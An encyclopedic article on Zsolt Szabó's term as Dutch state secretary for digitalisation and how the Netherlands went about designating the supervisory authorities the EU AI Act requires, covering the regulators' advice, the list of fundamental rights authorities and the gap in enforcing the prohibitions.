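# Zsolt Szabó and the designation of Dutch AI Act supervisory authorities

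## Szabó's post and the supervisors the AI Act required

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act leaves most of the supervision to the member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities. In the Netherlands, three members of the government shared responsibility for naming them, including Ferenc Zsolt Szabó, state secretary (a junior minister) for kingdom relations and digitalisation from 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025.

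During Szabó's term, two regulators advised the government on which bodies to choose, and the cabinet identified the authorities that already protect fundamental rights. Neither step gave anyone the power to enforce the Act. The cabinet must first propose supervisors in a bill, and parliament must pass it. In November 2024, Szabó told the lower house in written answers that designation needs a formal law and that supervisors can use their powers only once that law is in force (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). The cabinet published a draft in April 2026, after he had left office.

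### Career and the 2024 hearing

Szabó was born in Amsterdam in 1961, studied political science and spent most of his career in IT. The Government of the Netherlands' *Zsolt Szabó* page lists twelve years at the consultancy Computer Management Group and, in the spring of 2003, a few months running the interior ministry's department for public-sector information policy. From June 2003 to November 2006 he sat in the lower house for the VVD, the liberal People's Party for Freedom and Democracy, and spoke for it on subjects including digitalisation and defence. In *Motivatie* (2024), his letter of motivation for the state secretary's post, he recalled a report he had written as a member on how the government could improve its digital services.

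He then spent seventeen years as a vice president at the IT company Capgemini, a regular supplier to the Dutch government. When the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, asked him to join the new cabinet, he gave up his VVD membership at once, according to *Staatssecretaris moet knopen rond AI doorhakken*, an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities.

Candidates for that cabinet first appeared before the lower house. At his hearing on 20 June 2024, Szabó said that "AI needs to be centralised", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Incoming Dutch far-right digital minister to prioritise AI*. He was talking about government policy, and wanted to avoid conflicting local or regional policies and separate policies for each ministry. He wanted the same for cloud computing. Gemeente.nu also reported that he complained at the hearing that AI policy was too scattered across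 the ministries. Neither account has him discussing which regulator should enforce the AI Act, so the remark is not evidence that he favoured one central supervisor over several.

Szabó did speak about the harm that supervision is meant to prevent, telling the members that the use of algorithms should never compromise fundamental rights. He cited the childcare benefits scandal, in which discriminatory algorithms had got many citizens into trouble.

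### Three office-holders and one regulation

Szabó coordinated digital policy across the government and was responsible for rules and standards on AI and algorithms, but he had few means of compelling ministries, which remained responsible for their own use of AI. He was also the cabinet's point of contact for algorithm supervision by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent data protection authority. When members of parliament asked whether he could force a ministry to switch off an undesirable AI system, he referred them to the AI Act supervision then in preparation and said that his own role allowed him to monitor and coordinate. When they asked whether his mandate fell short, he told the Tweede Kamer that the task also required budget and capacity, and that final responsibility lay with the individual ministers.

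Corien Prins, who chaired the advisory Scientific Council for Government Policy, had warned in Gemeente.nu that everyone except the big technology companies would lose if Szabó's colleagues kept each other informed without aligning their policies.

Dirk Beljaarts, the minister of economic affairs, was the coordinating minister for the AI Act's implementation, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Akkoord gevraagd op Kamerbrief inzake vaststelling van autoriteiten* (2024), a note his officials wrote for him on 11 November 2024. The note asked him to sign a letter to parliament listing the fundamental rights authorities. Szabó, at the interior ministry, and Teun Struycken, state secretary for legal protection at the justice ministry, were to co-sign because they were responsible for drawing up the list, and questions about it would go to them.

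Szabó told parliament that the ministries involved were working out the wider design of supervision under the joint leadership of economic affairs, interior and justice. The economic affairs ministry gave the same description on 10 June 2025, a week after his departure, in another set of answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025). So economic affairs coordinated the implementation of the Act as a whole but shared the lead on choosing supervisors with the other two ministries.

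The regulators were also tied to different ministries. Szabó was the contact for the AP's work on algorithms, but the AP's money came from the justice ministry's budget, as members pointed out in a debate on 11 November 2024, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2024). The other regulator that advised on the Act, the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the government inspectorate for digital infrastructure, falls under the economic affairs ministry. At the debate, Barbara Kathmann of the opposition alliance GroenLinks-PvdA told Szabó and Beljaarts that she would rather have faced one minister for digital affairs with a proper budget.

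Two of the three office-holders then left on the same day, for reasons unconnected with AI. Wilders had presented new proposals on asylum and migration on 26 May 2025. After talks with the other coalition leaders, he withdrew his party's support for the cabinet on 3 June, and the PVV's ministers and state secretaries offered their resignations, as the prime minister, Schoof (2025), wrote to the King. A royal decree, *Besluit houdende verlening van ontslag aan vijf Ministers en vier Staatssecretarissen* (2025), dismissed Szabó and Beljaarts with immediate effect and put the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, in temporary charge of economic affairs. It does not mention Struycken. The government later told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that no constitutional rule had stopped the PVV members from staying on as caretakers. Szabó wrote on social media that he "would have liked to finish the job", referring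 to his post as a whole (The Daily Herald, *Zsolt Szabó reflects on Cabinet fall and legacy in Kingdom Relations*).

### What the Act covers

Which authority supervises a company or public body depends on the kind of AI it makes or uses. The cabinet explained the categories plainly in its letter to parliament of 20 April 2026, the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026).

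The Act bans some uses outright. One of these prohibited practices is the untargeted scraping of facial images with AI.

High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers and users have to meet requirements on matters such as data management and risk management. A system can count as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists products that the EU already regulates. AI in one of these products, such as a safety component in a lift, is high-risk if the existing rules already require an outside body to assess the product. A second part of Annex I covers sectors such as rail and aviation, where later rules for each sector will introduce the Act's requirements. Annex III lists about thirty applications in eight areas, including education, where it covers systems that assess pupils or students.

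Transparency duties apply to AI that people deal with directly or whose output they see. Chatbot users, for instance, must be told that they are talking to a machine, and the maker of a deepfake must disclose that AI generated it.

The European Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can build into many different applications. The division is less clear when a company builds such a model into, say, a recruitment tool. In *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (November 2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur expected national authorities to supervise many of the systems that contain these models. The AI Office could step in where one provider had made both the model and the system, but the regulators thought this would often not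 be the case.

### The four roles

A **market surveillance authority** is the body that can take action against an AI system. The term comes from EU product law, where these authorities keep non-compliant goods off the market. The AI Act adopts it in Article 3(26), according to an online guide to the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The authorities oversee the development, sale and use of AI systems, so they can examine both the company that built a system and the organisation that uses it. For example, they can check how a provider manages its data or whether it has analysed the risks to fundamental rights.

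A **fundamental rights authority** is a body that already enforces EU law on rights such as equal treatment or data protection. Each member state identifies which of its existing bodies fit the description in Article 77 and publishes the list. The Act gives these bodies some additional powers over Annex III systems, which Beljaarts, Szabó and Struycken set out in their letter of 19 November 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2024). A rights authority may demand the documentation of a high-risk system when its own work requires it, and may ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. The market surveillance authority must report serious incidents and risks to fundamental rights to the rights authority, and cooperate with it on any corrective measures.

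The **notifying authority** oversees the outside assessors whose certificates some high-risk AI systems need before they can go on sale. It decides which assessors are fit to do this work, reports them to the Commission and monitors them afterwards. Its role matters mainly for Annex I products. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, and providers in the other seven areas assess their own systems.

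Finally, one of the market surveillance authorities has to serve as the **single point of contact** for questions from the public and the Commission about supervision in that country. According to *Single Point of Contact*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the authorities of other member states use the contact point too. The role brings no extra power over AI systems.

When a school uses an AI system to grade its pupils, the developer certifies its own product, so no outside assessor or notifying authority is involved. The market surveillance authority can investigate both the developer and the school. If parents suspect discrimination, an equality body on the Article 77 list can demand the system's documentation. The education inspectorate still supervises the school under education law. It is a sectoral supervisor, a regulator that encounters AI in its existing work, and has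 no enforcement powers under the AI Act unless the national law also makes it a market surveillance authority.

The text of the Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 70* requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Governments have set up supervision in very different ways. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Finland spread it over several existing agencies.

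The AI Act limits a government's freedom to choose supervisors. For Annex I products and financial institutions, it makes the existing regulators the default supervisors, and a government needs reasons to depart from that. For law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, it requires a particularly independent authority, and supervision in the courts may not interfere with judicial independence. The Dutch government was freest to choose supervisors for the prohibited practices, the transparency duties and the rest of Annex III, where often no existing regulator covered the whole field.

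### The original timetable

The Act phased in its rules over three years. The dates below are the original ones, from Article 77 and the first version of Article 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*.

| Date | What the Act originally set for it |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Deadline for publishing the list of fundamental rights authorities |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions take effect |
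| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for designating market surveillance and notifying authorities and for setting penalties; rules for general-purpose models take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Requirements for Annex III systems and transparency duties take effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for Annex I systems take effect |

This sequence meant that the prohibitions took effect six months before any member state had to have a supervisor for them. The fundamental rights authorities came first in the schedule, but they could not use their new powers until the Annex III rules applied. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has since moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

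Szabó and his two colleagues faced a firm deadline of 2 August 2025, a year and a day after the Act entered into force. In that time the Netherlands had to choose its supervisors, draft a law, put it through the compulsory consultations and get it through both houses of parliament. Szabó told the Tweede Kamer that the Dutch government had asked for longer deadlines while the EU was negotiating the Act, but had not got them.

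## The AP's algorithm directorate and the advice on who should supervise

When Szabó took office in July 2024, the AP and the RDI had already sent the government two of their three pieces of advice on AI Act supervision. The AP had been coordinating the supervision of algorithms since January 2023 through a new department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), or algorithm directorate.

### The algorithm directorate

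In their agreement of December 2021, the coalition parties promised a supervisor to guard against opaque, discriminatory and arbitrary algorithms, and set aside money for it at the AP. A year later, Alexandra van Huffelen, Szabó's predecessor, justified the plan in a founding memo, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), citing the childcare benefits scandal and recruitment algorithms that had excluded people.

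In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners found no gaps in Dutch regulators' powers over government algorithms and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. Many of the experts the ministry consulted in 2022 thought no single body could supervise all algorithms and AI. They preferred to strengthen the existing regulators and had little enthusiasm for another complaints desk, because citizens already faced so many.

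The directorate's tasks reflect those doubts. It looks for risks that cut across sectors, helps regulators work together and encourages them to explain the rules in the same way. It also examines algorithms that use no personal data, which data protection law does not cover. Twice a year the AP publishes a report on the risks of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands. In the third edition, from summer 2024, the AP warned that regulation and risk control were not keeping pace with the technology. In *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024), it added that local authorities were often not aware enough of how their AI systems could affect fundamental rights.

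The budget for this work was €1 million in 2023, rising to €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. From 2023, the justice ministry separately gave the AP €2.61 million a year to enforce data protection law on algorithms. In the directorate's first year, the AP had more than twice as much new money for enforcement as for coordination.

Only the enforcement work came with powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AP can fine an organisation or make it stop processing personal data, but the directorate could do neither. Van Huffelen explained in a letter of 24 May 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023) that the directorate took over no powers from other regulators, and that the AP had no casting vote when regulators disagreed about an algorithm. For instance, if an AI system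 in health care processes personal data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree on how to enforce the rules.

Several members of parliament had expected more. In a February 2023 debate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023), Van Baarle of the party DENK called the new body a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted it to walk into organisations and inspect their computers. Slootweg, a Christian Democrat, thought it might be more of an expertise centre. Leijten of the Socialist Party agreed, and suggested that the Court of Audit might be a more logical choice because it already examined algorithms. Leijten repeated the "expertise centre" description in a motion the following month (*Motie van het lid Leijten*, 2023).

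Van Huffelen answered that the AP was no toothless watchdog, according to the IT news site Computable. She pointed to a €2.75 million fine it had imposed on the tax authority for discriminatory use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality. But the AP had imposed that fine as the data protection authority. The fine was good evidence that the AP could punish the misuse of personal data in an algorithm, but it didn't show that the directorate could take action against anyone.

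In October 2023, the employers' federation VNO-NCW (2023) argued for detaching the directorate from the AP so that it could coordinate the other regulators from a more independent position. At a parliamentary debate in April 2024, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024), Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC called for a well-equipped AP that could overrule others. Valize of the PVV asked whether the directorate had enough staff for its tasks.

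The AI Act would settle part of this argument, because a market surveillance authority can act against an AI system even if it uses no personal data. The Netherlands still had to decide who would get that power.

### Two options for Annex III

The three office-holders then responsible asked the AP and the RDI for joint advice. The AP was the coordinating supervisor for algorithms, and the RDI chaired an AI working group of more than twenty regulators. Almost any regulator that might receive a role under the Act could therefore have a say.

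They sent their first advice on 7 November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. For AI in products that the EU already regulated, they wanted to keep the five existing product regulators. Annex III was harder because most of its areas, such as education and public services, had no market surveillance authority, although various inspectorates worked in parts of them.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur saw two options. The government could give the new powers in each area to the nearest sectoral supervisor, such as the education inspectorate for AI in education, or to one broad authority that would draw on the sectoral supervisors' knowledge. It could choose differently for each area. Even if it preferred sectoral supervisors, it would need a broad authority for uses that no existing regulator covered, including some in public services.

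The regulators then drew up a sheet for each category of Annex III in workshops and compared the aims, mandates and powers of the bodies involved. In the second advice, of 16 May 2024, they concluded that in most areas the sectoral supervisor was not the obvious choice. They recommended a small group of authorities, with the AP responsible for most of the annex.

### The case for sectoral supervisors

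The main argument for sectoral supervision is that the harm an AI system does depends heavily on where and how people use it. The experts consulted in 2022 had stressed this, and the RDI repeated it to members of parliament shortly before the final advice. The RDI's *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* urged them to put the sectoral supervisor first, because its knowledge of the field allows it to weigh the risks properly. Sectoral supervision also lets companies and public bodies keep dealing with a regulator they already know.

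In their joint advice, the AP and the RDI accepted that inspectorates know the risks of AI in schools, workplaces and government well. But those inspectorates mostly oversee organisations that use AI, while market surveillance also covers importers, distributors and, above all, the companies that develop the systems. A developer of school software may have no other dealings with the education inspectorate.

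The work would also be new to most inspectorates. They would have to operate under EU product law and be ready to take a faulty system off the market. They would need to judge risks to fundamental rights in general, including privacy, equal treatment and legal protection, whereas their present work touches only on particular rights. Each would have to hire its own AI specialists. The AP and RDI concluded that this would be expensive and would fit badly with the inspectorates' purpose.

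The RDI signed this advice and also asked parliament to put the sectoral supervisor first. The examples in its position paper largely explain how it could do both. They were the financial regulators for financial institutions, the health inspectorate for suppliers of medical equipment and the transport inspectorate for traffic management systems. In these fields a regulator already had closely related duties, and the joint advice left the work with that regulator. The disagreement over sectoral supervision is about areas such as education and employment, where the inspectorates know the users well but have little to do with the makers.

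For those areas, the regulators' argument is convincing on the makers. It is weaker on context, since the AP would have to get its knowledge of classrooms and workplaces from others. The regulators wanted the inspectorates to help set priorities for market surveillance and to report the problems they saw. That would work only if the inspectorates had the time and the law allowed them to share what they knew.

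The AP also had an interest in the outcome, since the advice it helped write gave it most of the new work. But the Inspectieraad, the joint council of the national inspectorates, approved the second advice on 1 May 2024 and the final one on 8 October. A forum of digital regulators also approved both. The inspectorates had therefore, at least collectively, backed a plan that gave several of them no new powers.

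### The allocation

The third and final advice, of 7 November 2024, was the only one addressed to Szabó. In it the regulators added product supervision and the transparency duties to the plan from May. Together the advices gave this division:

| Part of the AI Act | Recommended market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Annex I: toys, gas appliances, consumer machines | NVWA, the food and consumer product safety authority |
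| Annex I: lifts, pressure equipment, machines for professional use | Labour inspectorate |
| Annex I: recreational craft, cableways | ILT, the transport and environment inspectorate |
| Annex I: radio equipment | RDI |
| Annex I: medical devices | Health inspectorate |
| Annex III: critical infrastructure | ILT, mainly for road traffic and water; RDI, mainly for digital infrastructure and energy |
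| Annex III: credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance | AFM, the financial markets authority, and DNB, the central bank, for financial services; AP elsewhere |
| Annex III: biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency calls | AP |
| Annex III: law enforcement, migration, courts and democratic processes | AP |
| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
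| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions |

Existing product regulators would keep their fields, but AI can blur the boundaries between them. The labour inspectorate supervises machines for professional use. If faulty AI in such a machine made food unsafe, the NVWA would have an interest too, and the regulators could not yet say which of the two would be in charge. The RDI would coordinate supervision of Annex I, provide technical expertise and take on systems that did not fit one regulator's field. The bodies that already approved outside assessors would continue to do so, and the RDI would handle applications that fell outside the existing product rules or covered several of them.

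In finance, the regulators followed the Act's default of using existing supervisors. The Act's requirements overlap with financial law, and in some cases a bank that complies with the financial rules counts as complying with the Act. The regulators thought this arrangement could work well only if the same supervisor applied both sets of rules.

The government had little choice over who would supervise AI used by the police, migration authorities and courts. The Act requires either the data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The regulators considered the AP the natural candidate because it already supervised data protection. They wanted the justice and security inspectorate to work closely with the AP because it had a good view of how the police, migration authorities and courts used AI.

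In the May advice, the regulators recommended that the AP supervise AI in the courts, but they still had to explore how an outside authority could inspect a judge's AI system without affecting judicial independence. They also noted that a court or an independent administrative body must authorise police use of biometric identification, and that it was unclear how this authorisation would relate to the AP's supervision.

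The reasons for having the AP supervise the prohibitions were more practical. Most of the prohibitions, such as the ban on scraping facial images, are close to the biometric uses in Annex III or to data protection law. For the others, including manipulation and social scoring, it seemed more efficient to use the same authority. The AP would have to coordinate with the consumer authority, ACM, which already acts against misleading practices under consumer law.

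The regulators considered dividing the transparency duties according to the two annexes. They rejected this because many chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems, while others can serve several high-risk areas. A split would have given some systems more than one supervisor and still required another supervisor for the rest.

The regulators also advised the government to identify at least two fundamental rights authorities: the AP, for data protection, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for equal treatment and fundamental rights more broadly. The AP would then be both a market surveillance authority and a fundamental rights authority under the Act, and its internal organisation would have to account for the difference between the two roles.

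### Coordination and the sharing of information

Because so many bodies were involved, the AP and RDI proposed to coordinate the system together. The RDI would concentrate on products and technology, and the AP on Annex III and fundamental rights. They would also run a secretariat to prepare the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, where the member states discuss how to apply the Act. They wanted the implementation act to establish both tasks.

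The law mattered most for bodies such as the education inspectorate. The EU rules on cooperation between market surveillance and fundamental rights authorities are of limited use to a sectoral supervisor that is neither kind of authority. Without a further legal basis, the AP might find a problem with an AI system and be unable to share the details with the inspectorate that oversees the system's users.

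The regulators therefore asked for two provisions in the implementation act. The first would provide a basis for a general cooperation agreement, which pairs of regulators could supplement with their own arrangements. The second would let all the supervisors involved exchange the information they needed, within the limits of privacy and trade secrecy. Exchanges involving financial regulators would need particular care because the law restricts what those regulators may share. The regulators' three most urgent requests were these provisions, the designation of supervisors (above all for the prohibitions), and the identification of the rights authorities.

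In the agreement, the supervisors would set out when to tell each other about incidents, risks and current investigations. They would also agree on how to interpret shared terms and what to do when their powers overlap. A company or school should not have to answer the same questions twice or face several interventions over one problem.

### A faulty system in nearly every school

The regulators used a hypothetical example from education to show why such an agreement was needed. Almost all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess their pupils' performance, but the system turns out not to meet the AI Act's product requirements and may be discriminating against some pupils.

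Under the proposed allocation, the AP would be the market surveillance authority. It could instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and restrict its sale and use until the producer had done so. This would deal with a defect for all schools at once. The education inspectorate, with only its powers under education law, could not give the producer such instructions. It could act against a school that failed in its own responsibilities, but that would not repair the product.

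That reach is also why the inspectorate must be involved. An order from the AP would leave nearly every secondary school without its usual means of assessing pupils, which could do serious damage during an exam period. But if the AP waited, the system might go on discriminating. The inspectorate knows what schools can manage without, and could help the AP design a measure that controls the risk while lessons and assessments continue.

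The AP and the inspectorate might still disagree. The regulators suggested that the cooperation agreement could require them to announce an intervention in good time, consult each other and follow a set procedure for resolving differences. They did not propose a veto for the inspectorate. Each supervisor would remain independent and keep its formal responsibilities, so the AP would still decide whether to restrict the product.

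### Staff and money

The regulators said they could take on the new tasks only with enough staff and money. They said this included the sectoral supervisors that would receive no powers under the Act, since these would have to spend time advising the AP and passing on what they saw. If a minister adopted the proposed division of tasks, the regulators wanted to agree on funding before accepting the work.

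They gave no estimate of the cost. For Annex I, they did not yet know how many companies each regulator would have to supervise, partly because the product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the businesses they cover. It was also unclear where the money would come from. A regulator normally gets its budget through its own ministry, which works poorly for a task shared by many regulators. The RDI suggested to parliament that central government funding might work better. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that its budget already lagged far behind the country's digitalisation.

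The AP would also have to reorganise, because supervising products requires a different way of working from enforcing the GDPR. It wanted to keep the new task recognisably separate, as it had done with the algorithm directorate. The cabinet adopted that principle in April 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). In November 2024, the AP and the other supervisors still had to work out what they would need, using the feasibility tests that regulators carry out before they take on new duties.

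## What the cabinet decided while Szabó was in office

Szabó left office seven months after the AP and the RDI sent their final advice. In that time the cabinet had met one of their three urgent requests, by identifying the fundamental rights authorities. It had not designated a market surveillance authority, even for the prohibitions, and the law meant to help regulators cooperate and share information did not yet exist.

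### The list of fundamental rights authorities

On 19 November 2024, Beljaarts, Szabó and Struycken sent parliament and the European Commission the Dutch list of fundamental rights authorities. It was 17 days late. Their letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, named six bodies. Two were the ones the regulators had recommended: the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the AP. The other four came from the judiciary:

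- the procurator general at the Supreme Court
- the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State
- the board of the Central Appeals Tribunal
- the board of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal

The judicial bodies are included because the GDPR bars data protection authorities, such as the AP, from supervising how courts process personal data when acting as courts, since this could threaten the independence of judges. The EU directive on data protection in law enforcement makes a similar exception. In the Netherlands, the four judicial bodies supervise this processing instead. If a judge used an AI system to help decide a case and it mishandled the parties' data, one of these bodies would have to deal with it.

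This was consistent with the advice, which had recommended naming "at least" the institute and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur also mentioned that the Commission had sent governments an explanation of Article 77 in late September 2024, too late for the two regulators to use. The ministries had it when they completed the list.

The economic affairs ministry prepared the letter, and its note to Beljaarts of 11 November was marked as agreed by Szabó and Struycken. Their ministries, interior and justice, had drawn up the list of Dutch bodies that enforce EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The AI Act does not specify which laws those are, so the two ministries had to work out which bodies qualified, in consultation with the bodies themselves. According to the economic affairs ministry, this took longer than expected, and the Commission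 allowed a few weeks' delay.

The list did not make any of the six bodies a market surveillance authority, because Article 77 covers only their existing tasks and a new enforcement power needed a formal law. According to the letter, the market surveillance authorities had yet to be designated. The AP's place on the list therefore left open whether it would also get the much larger role that it and the RDI had proposed.

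The list had little immediate effect, since the additional powers would not start until August 2026 under the original timetable. The three office-holders called the list a "living document" and said they were still examining whether other bodies belonged on it.

### Prohibitions without a supervisor

The AI Act's prohibitions bound Dutch companies and public bodies from 2 February 2025, because an EU regulation applies without a national law. But no Dutch authority could use the Act to investigate a prohibited system or order its withdrawal.

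This gap resulted from the Act's timetable, so the Netherlands was not yet in breach. But the AP and the RDI had asked the cabinet to treat the prohibitions as urgent, and some members of parliament were also worried.

On 28 January 2025, five days before the prohibitions took effect, Kathmann raised the matter in a debate with Szabó and Struycken. She was particularly concerned about real-time facial recognition without a legal basis. She said that when parliament adopted her earlier motion to stop unlawful facial recognition, the government had assured her that the AI Act would solve the problem. The Act's first rules were about to apply, and there was still no Dutch law. She asked Szabó for a clear yes or no on whether the Netherlands would comply from the following week.

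Szabó answered yes, adding that "as far as is known" the Dutch government complied with the first provisions on prohibited systems. He said that a prohibited system had to be switched off. Kathmann was astonished and, citing the Court of Audit, said that the government lacked insight into half the AI systems it used. She asked whether anyone had checked that half. Szabó hesitated and promised to return to the question. Later in the debate he explained that organisations had made it a priority to look specifically for prohibited practices, and that only a limited number of applications were involved (Tweede Kamer).

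His explanation makes the answer more plausible, since an organisation can look for a few banned uses without first describing every algorithm it has. But the answer still relied on organisations checking themselves. Szabó acknowledged in the same debate that the total number of algorithms with a significant effect on people was unknown. The public register held just over 700 entries, while one member cited a newspaper's cautious estimate of 16,000 algorithms in government. Kathmann had asked about the Netherlands, but Szabó's answer covered only the government. He did not say who would act if a company broke the rules.

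Speaking more generally about supervision, Szabó told the members, "Without supervision there is no compliance," and stressed that the new supervision would also cover the government. The cabinet was preparing it under the direction of the minister of economic affairs and would present its position during 2025. Work on the implementation act had begun. When Kathmann asked how and when the Netherlands would meet the rest of the Act's requirements, Szabó said he would pass her questions to that minister.

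Szabó did not say whether he agreed with the regulators that the AP should supervise the prohibitions, nor did he mention temporary supervision for the period before the law was ready. At a short follow-up debate on 20 February, less than three weeks after the prohibitions took effect, he discussed the algorithm register and several motions but not the choice of supervisors, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

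### What regulators could still do

Existing law covered part of the gap. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) could use the GDPR against a company that scraped facial images from the internet, for example, because those images are personal data. In their final advice, the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur argued that the AP could already act under the GDPR whenever the processing of personal data violated any right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the ban on discrimination and the protection of children. The consumer authority and the sectoral supervisors also kept their existing powers.

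An example from the January debate shows that an algorithm used in the justice system could be challenged without the AI Act. Police and prosecutors used Preselect Recidive to estimate the risk that a young suspect would reoffend. Six Dijkstra asked whether it met the AP's conditions for such risk selection under the GDPR, which included regular checks for discrimination and meaningful human involvement. Struycken replied that prosecutors used the result only as advice, alongside other information, and that his ministry had started to improve the tool. He said the authorities should not use it if it could not meet all the conditions (Tweede Kamer).

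Existing law was weaker against the developers of AI systems. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer used such a system, the AP could investigate how the employer handled employees' data and order it to stop. But the developer might not process the data itself, and the GDPR does not let the AP take a product off the market, so the AP might have to deal with one employer after another while the developer went on selling the system.

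A regulator may also lack the time to use a power it has. In a debate on 18 March, Dral of the VVD described a request about deepfake pornography that Offlimits, an organisation against online abuse, had made to the AP in early October 2024. In January the AP confirmed that it was considering how best to use its time and resources on the wider problem. The website in question went offline only in March. Dral thought the AP should have given the case a much higher priority. Van Nispen of the Socialist Party blamed the AP's lack of money and staff, and pointed out that the AP was not the only body responsible for helping victims (Tweede Kamer).

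### Cooperation and information sharing

The cabinet agreed with the regulators that they would have to work together but did not give them the legal provisions they had asked for. In their November letter, the three office-holders called good cooperation crucial, especially between the rights authorities and the future market surveillance authorities. The note to Beljaarts left the details to the implementation act. While drafting the act, officials would look at how the rights authorities' powers and their cooperation with other supervisors would work in practice, and whether this required Dutch rules (Ministerie van Economische Zaken).

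That was narrower than the regulators' question, because it left out bodies that were not on the list, such as the education inspectorate. The regulators had also asked the ministries to find out whether a Dutch supervisor would need a legal basis to forward certain complaints to the European AI Office, such as a complaint from a company that had built its product on another developer's model.

At the March debate, MP Valize asked how the bodies on the list would cooperate, whether one of them would coordinate the others, and when parliament would hear more about changes to the list (Tweede Kamer).

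A week later, the upper house's digitalisation committee received a technical briefing on AI policy. The slides, in the Eerste Kamer's *Technische briefing commissie Digitalisering* (2025), listed setting up supervision and drafting the implementation act among the tasks in implementing the AI Act. They named no future supervisors and did not quote Szabó. The timeline marked August 2025 as the start of the rules for general-purpose models but omitted the deadline for designating supervisors, which was little more than four months away.

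The regulators could still prepare without a new law. After their final advice, they planned to practise with hypothetical cases and work out a form of cooperation they could all accept. This could help them agree on who should do what, but it could not lift a legal restriction on sharing information.

### Money for the AP

The regulators had made their new tasks conditional on sufficient funding. In January, Szabó told members that the cabinet was increasing the budget for algorithm supervision at the AP in 2025, particularly for the algorithm directorate, but he gave no amount. The increase was not meant for enforcing the AI Act, and it was probably not new money, because Van Huffelen's 2022 plan had already included a rise for 2025.

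Struycken, who was responsible for the AP's funding, answered the questions about its overall budget. The AP had asked for €111 million during the cabinet's formation and was receiving €49 million in 2025. He said the €49 million was twice what it had received five years earlier and much more than similar authorities got in comparable countries. Citing a report by the consultancy KPMG, he said he saw no sign that the AP lacked money for its existing GDPR work.

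Several members wanted to see the reasoning in writing. Kathmann called the AP's funding a "black box". Struycken refused to promise a letter. He asked them to wait for an evaluation the AP had commissioned of its own work, and said he would respond to it. He also said the AI Act might give the AP additional tasks, in which case the ministry would work out with the AP how much extra money it needed and inform parliament (Tweede Kamer). During the debate, Szabó took no position on whether the AP's total budget was sufficient.

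Struycken's approach was reasonable as budgeting, but it made the funding depend on a decision the cabinet had not yet made. Until the cabinet chose the supervisors, the AP could not know how many people it would need for the work.

### Careful design or failure to act in time

The cabinet arguably needed time. Three ministries had to agree on a system involving more than twenty regulators, and they received the final advice less than nine months before the August deadline. Even then, the regulators had not worked out what supervision would cost or how to divide some cases. Choosing too quickly could have left companies with several supervisors or given an inspectorate work it could not do. The November letter also said the cabinet would consider the rights authorities and the market surveillance authorities together, which is sensible when one body may have both roles.

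The list was probably late because the ministries had a difficult legal question to answer, the Commission had agreed to the delay, and the new powers were still almost two years away. The finished list was more complete than the regulators' own proposal.

It is less convincing for the prohibitions. In May 2024, before Szabó took office, the regulators had already recommended a small group of supervisors for them, with the AP in the main role. The cabinet could have considered a short bill for the prohibitions alone and left the harder choices for later. Such a bill might not have passed by February, but it would have had a better chance of meeting the August deadline than a law for the whole system. Szabó did not mention this option in January. He promised a cabinet position "this year", which could have meant after August, and the position was only a step towards a bill.

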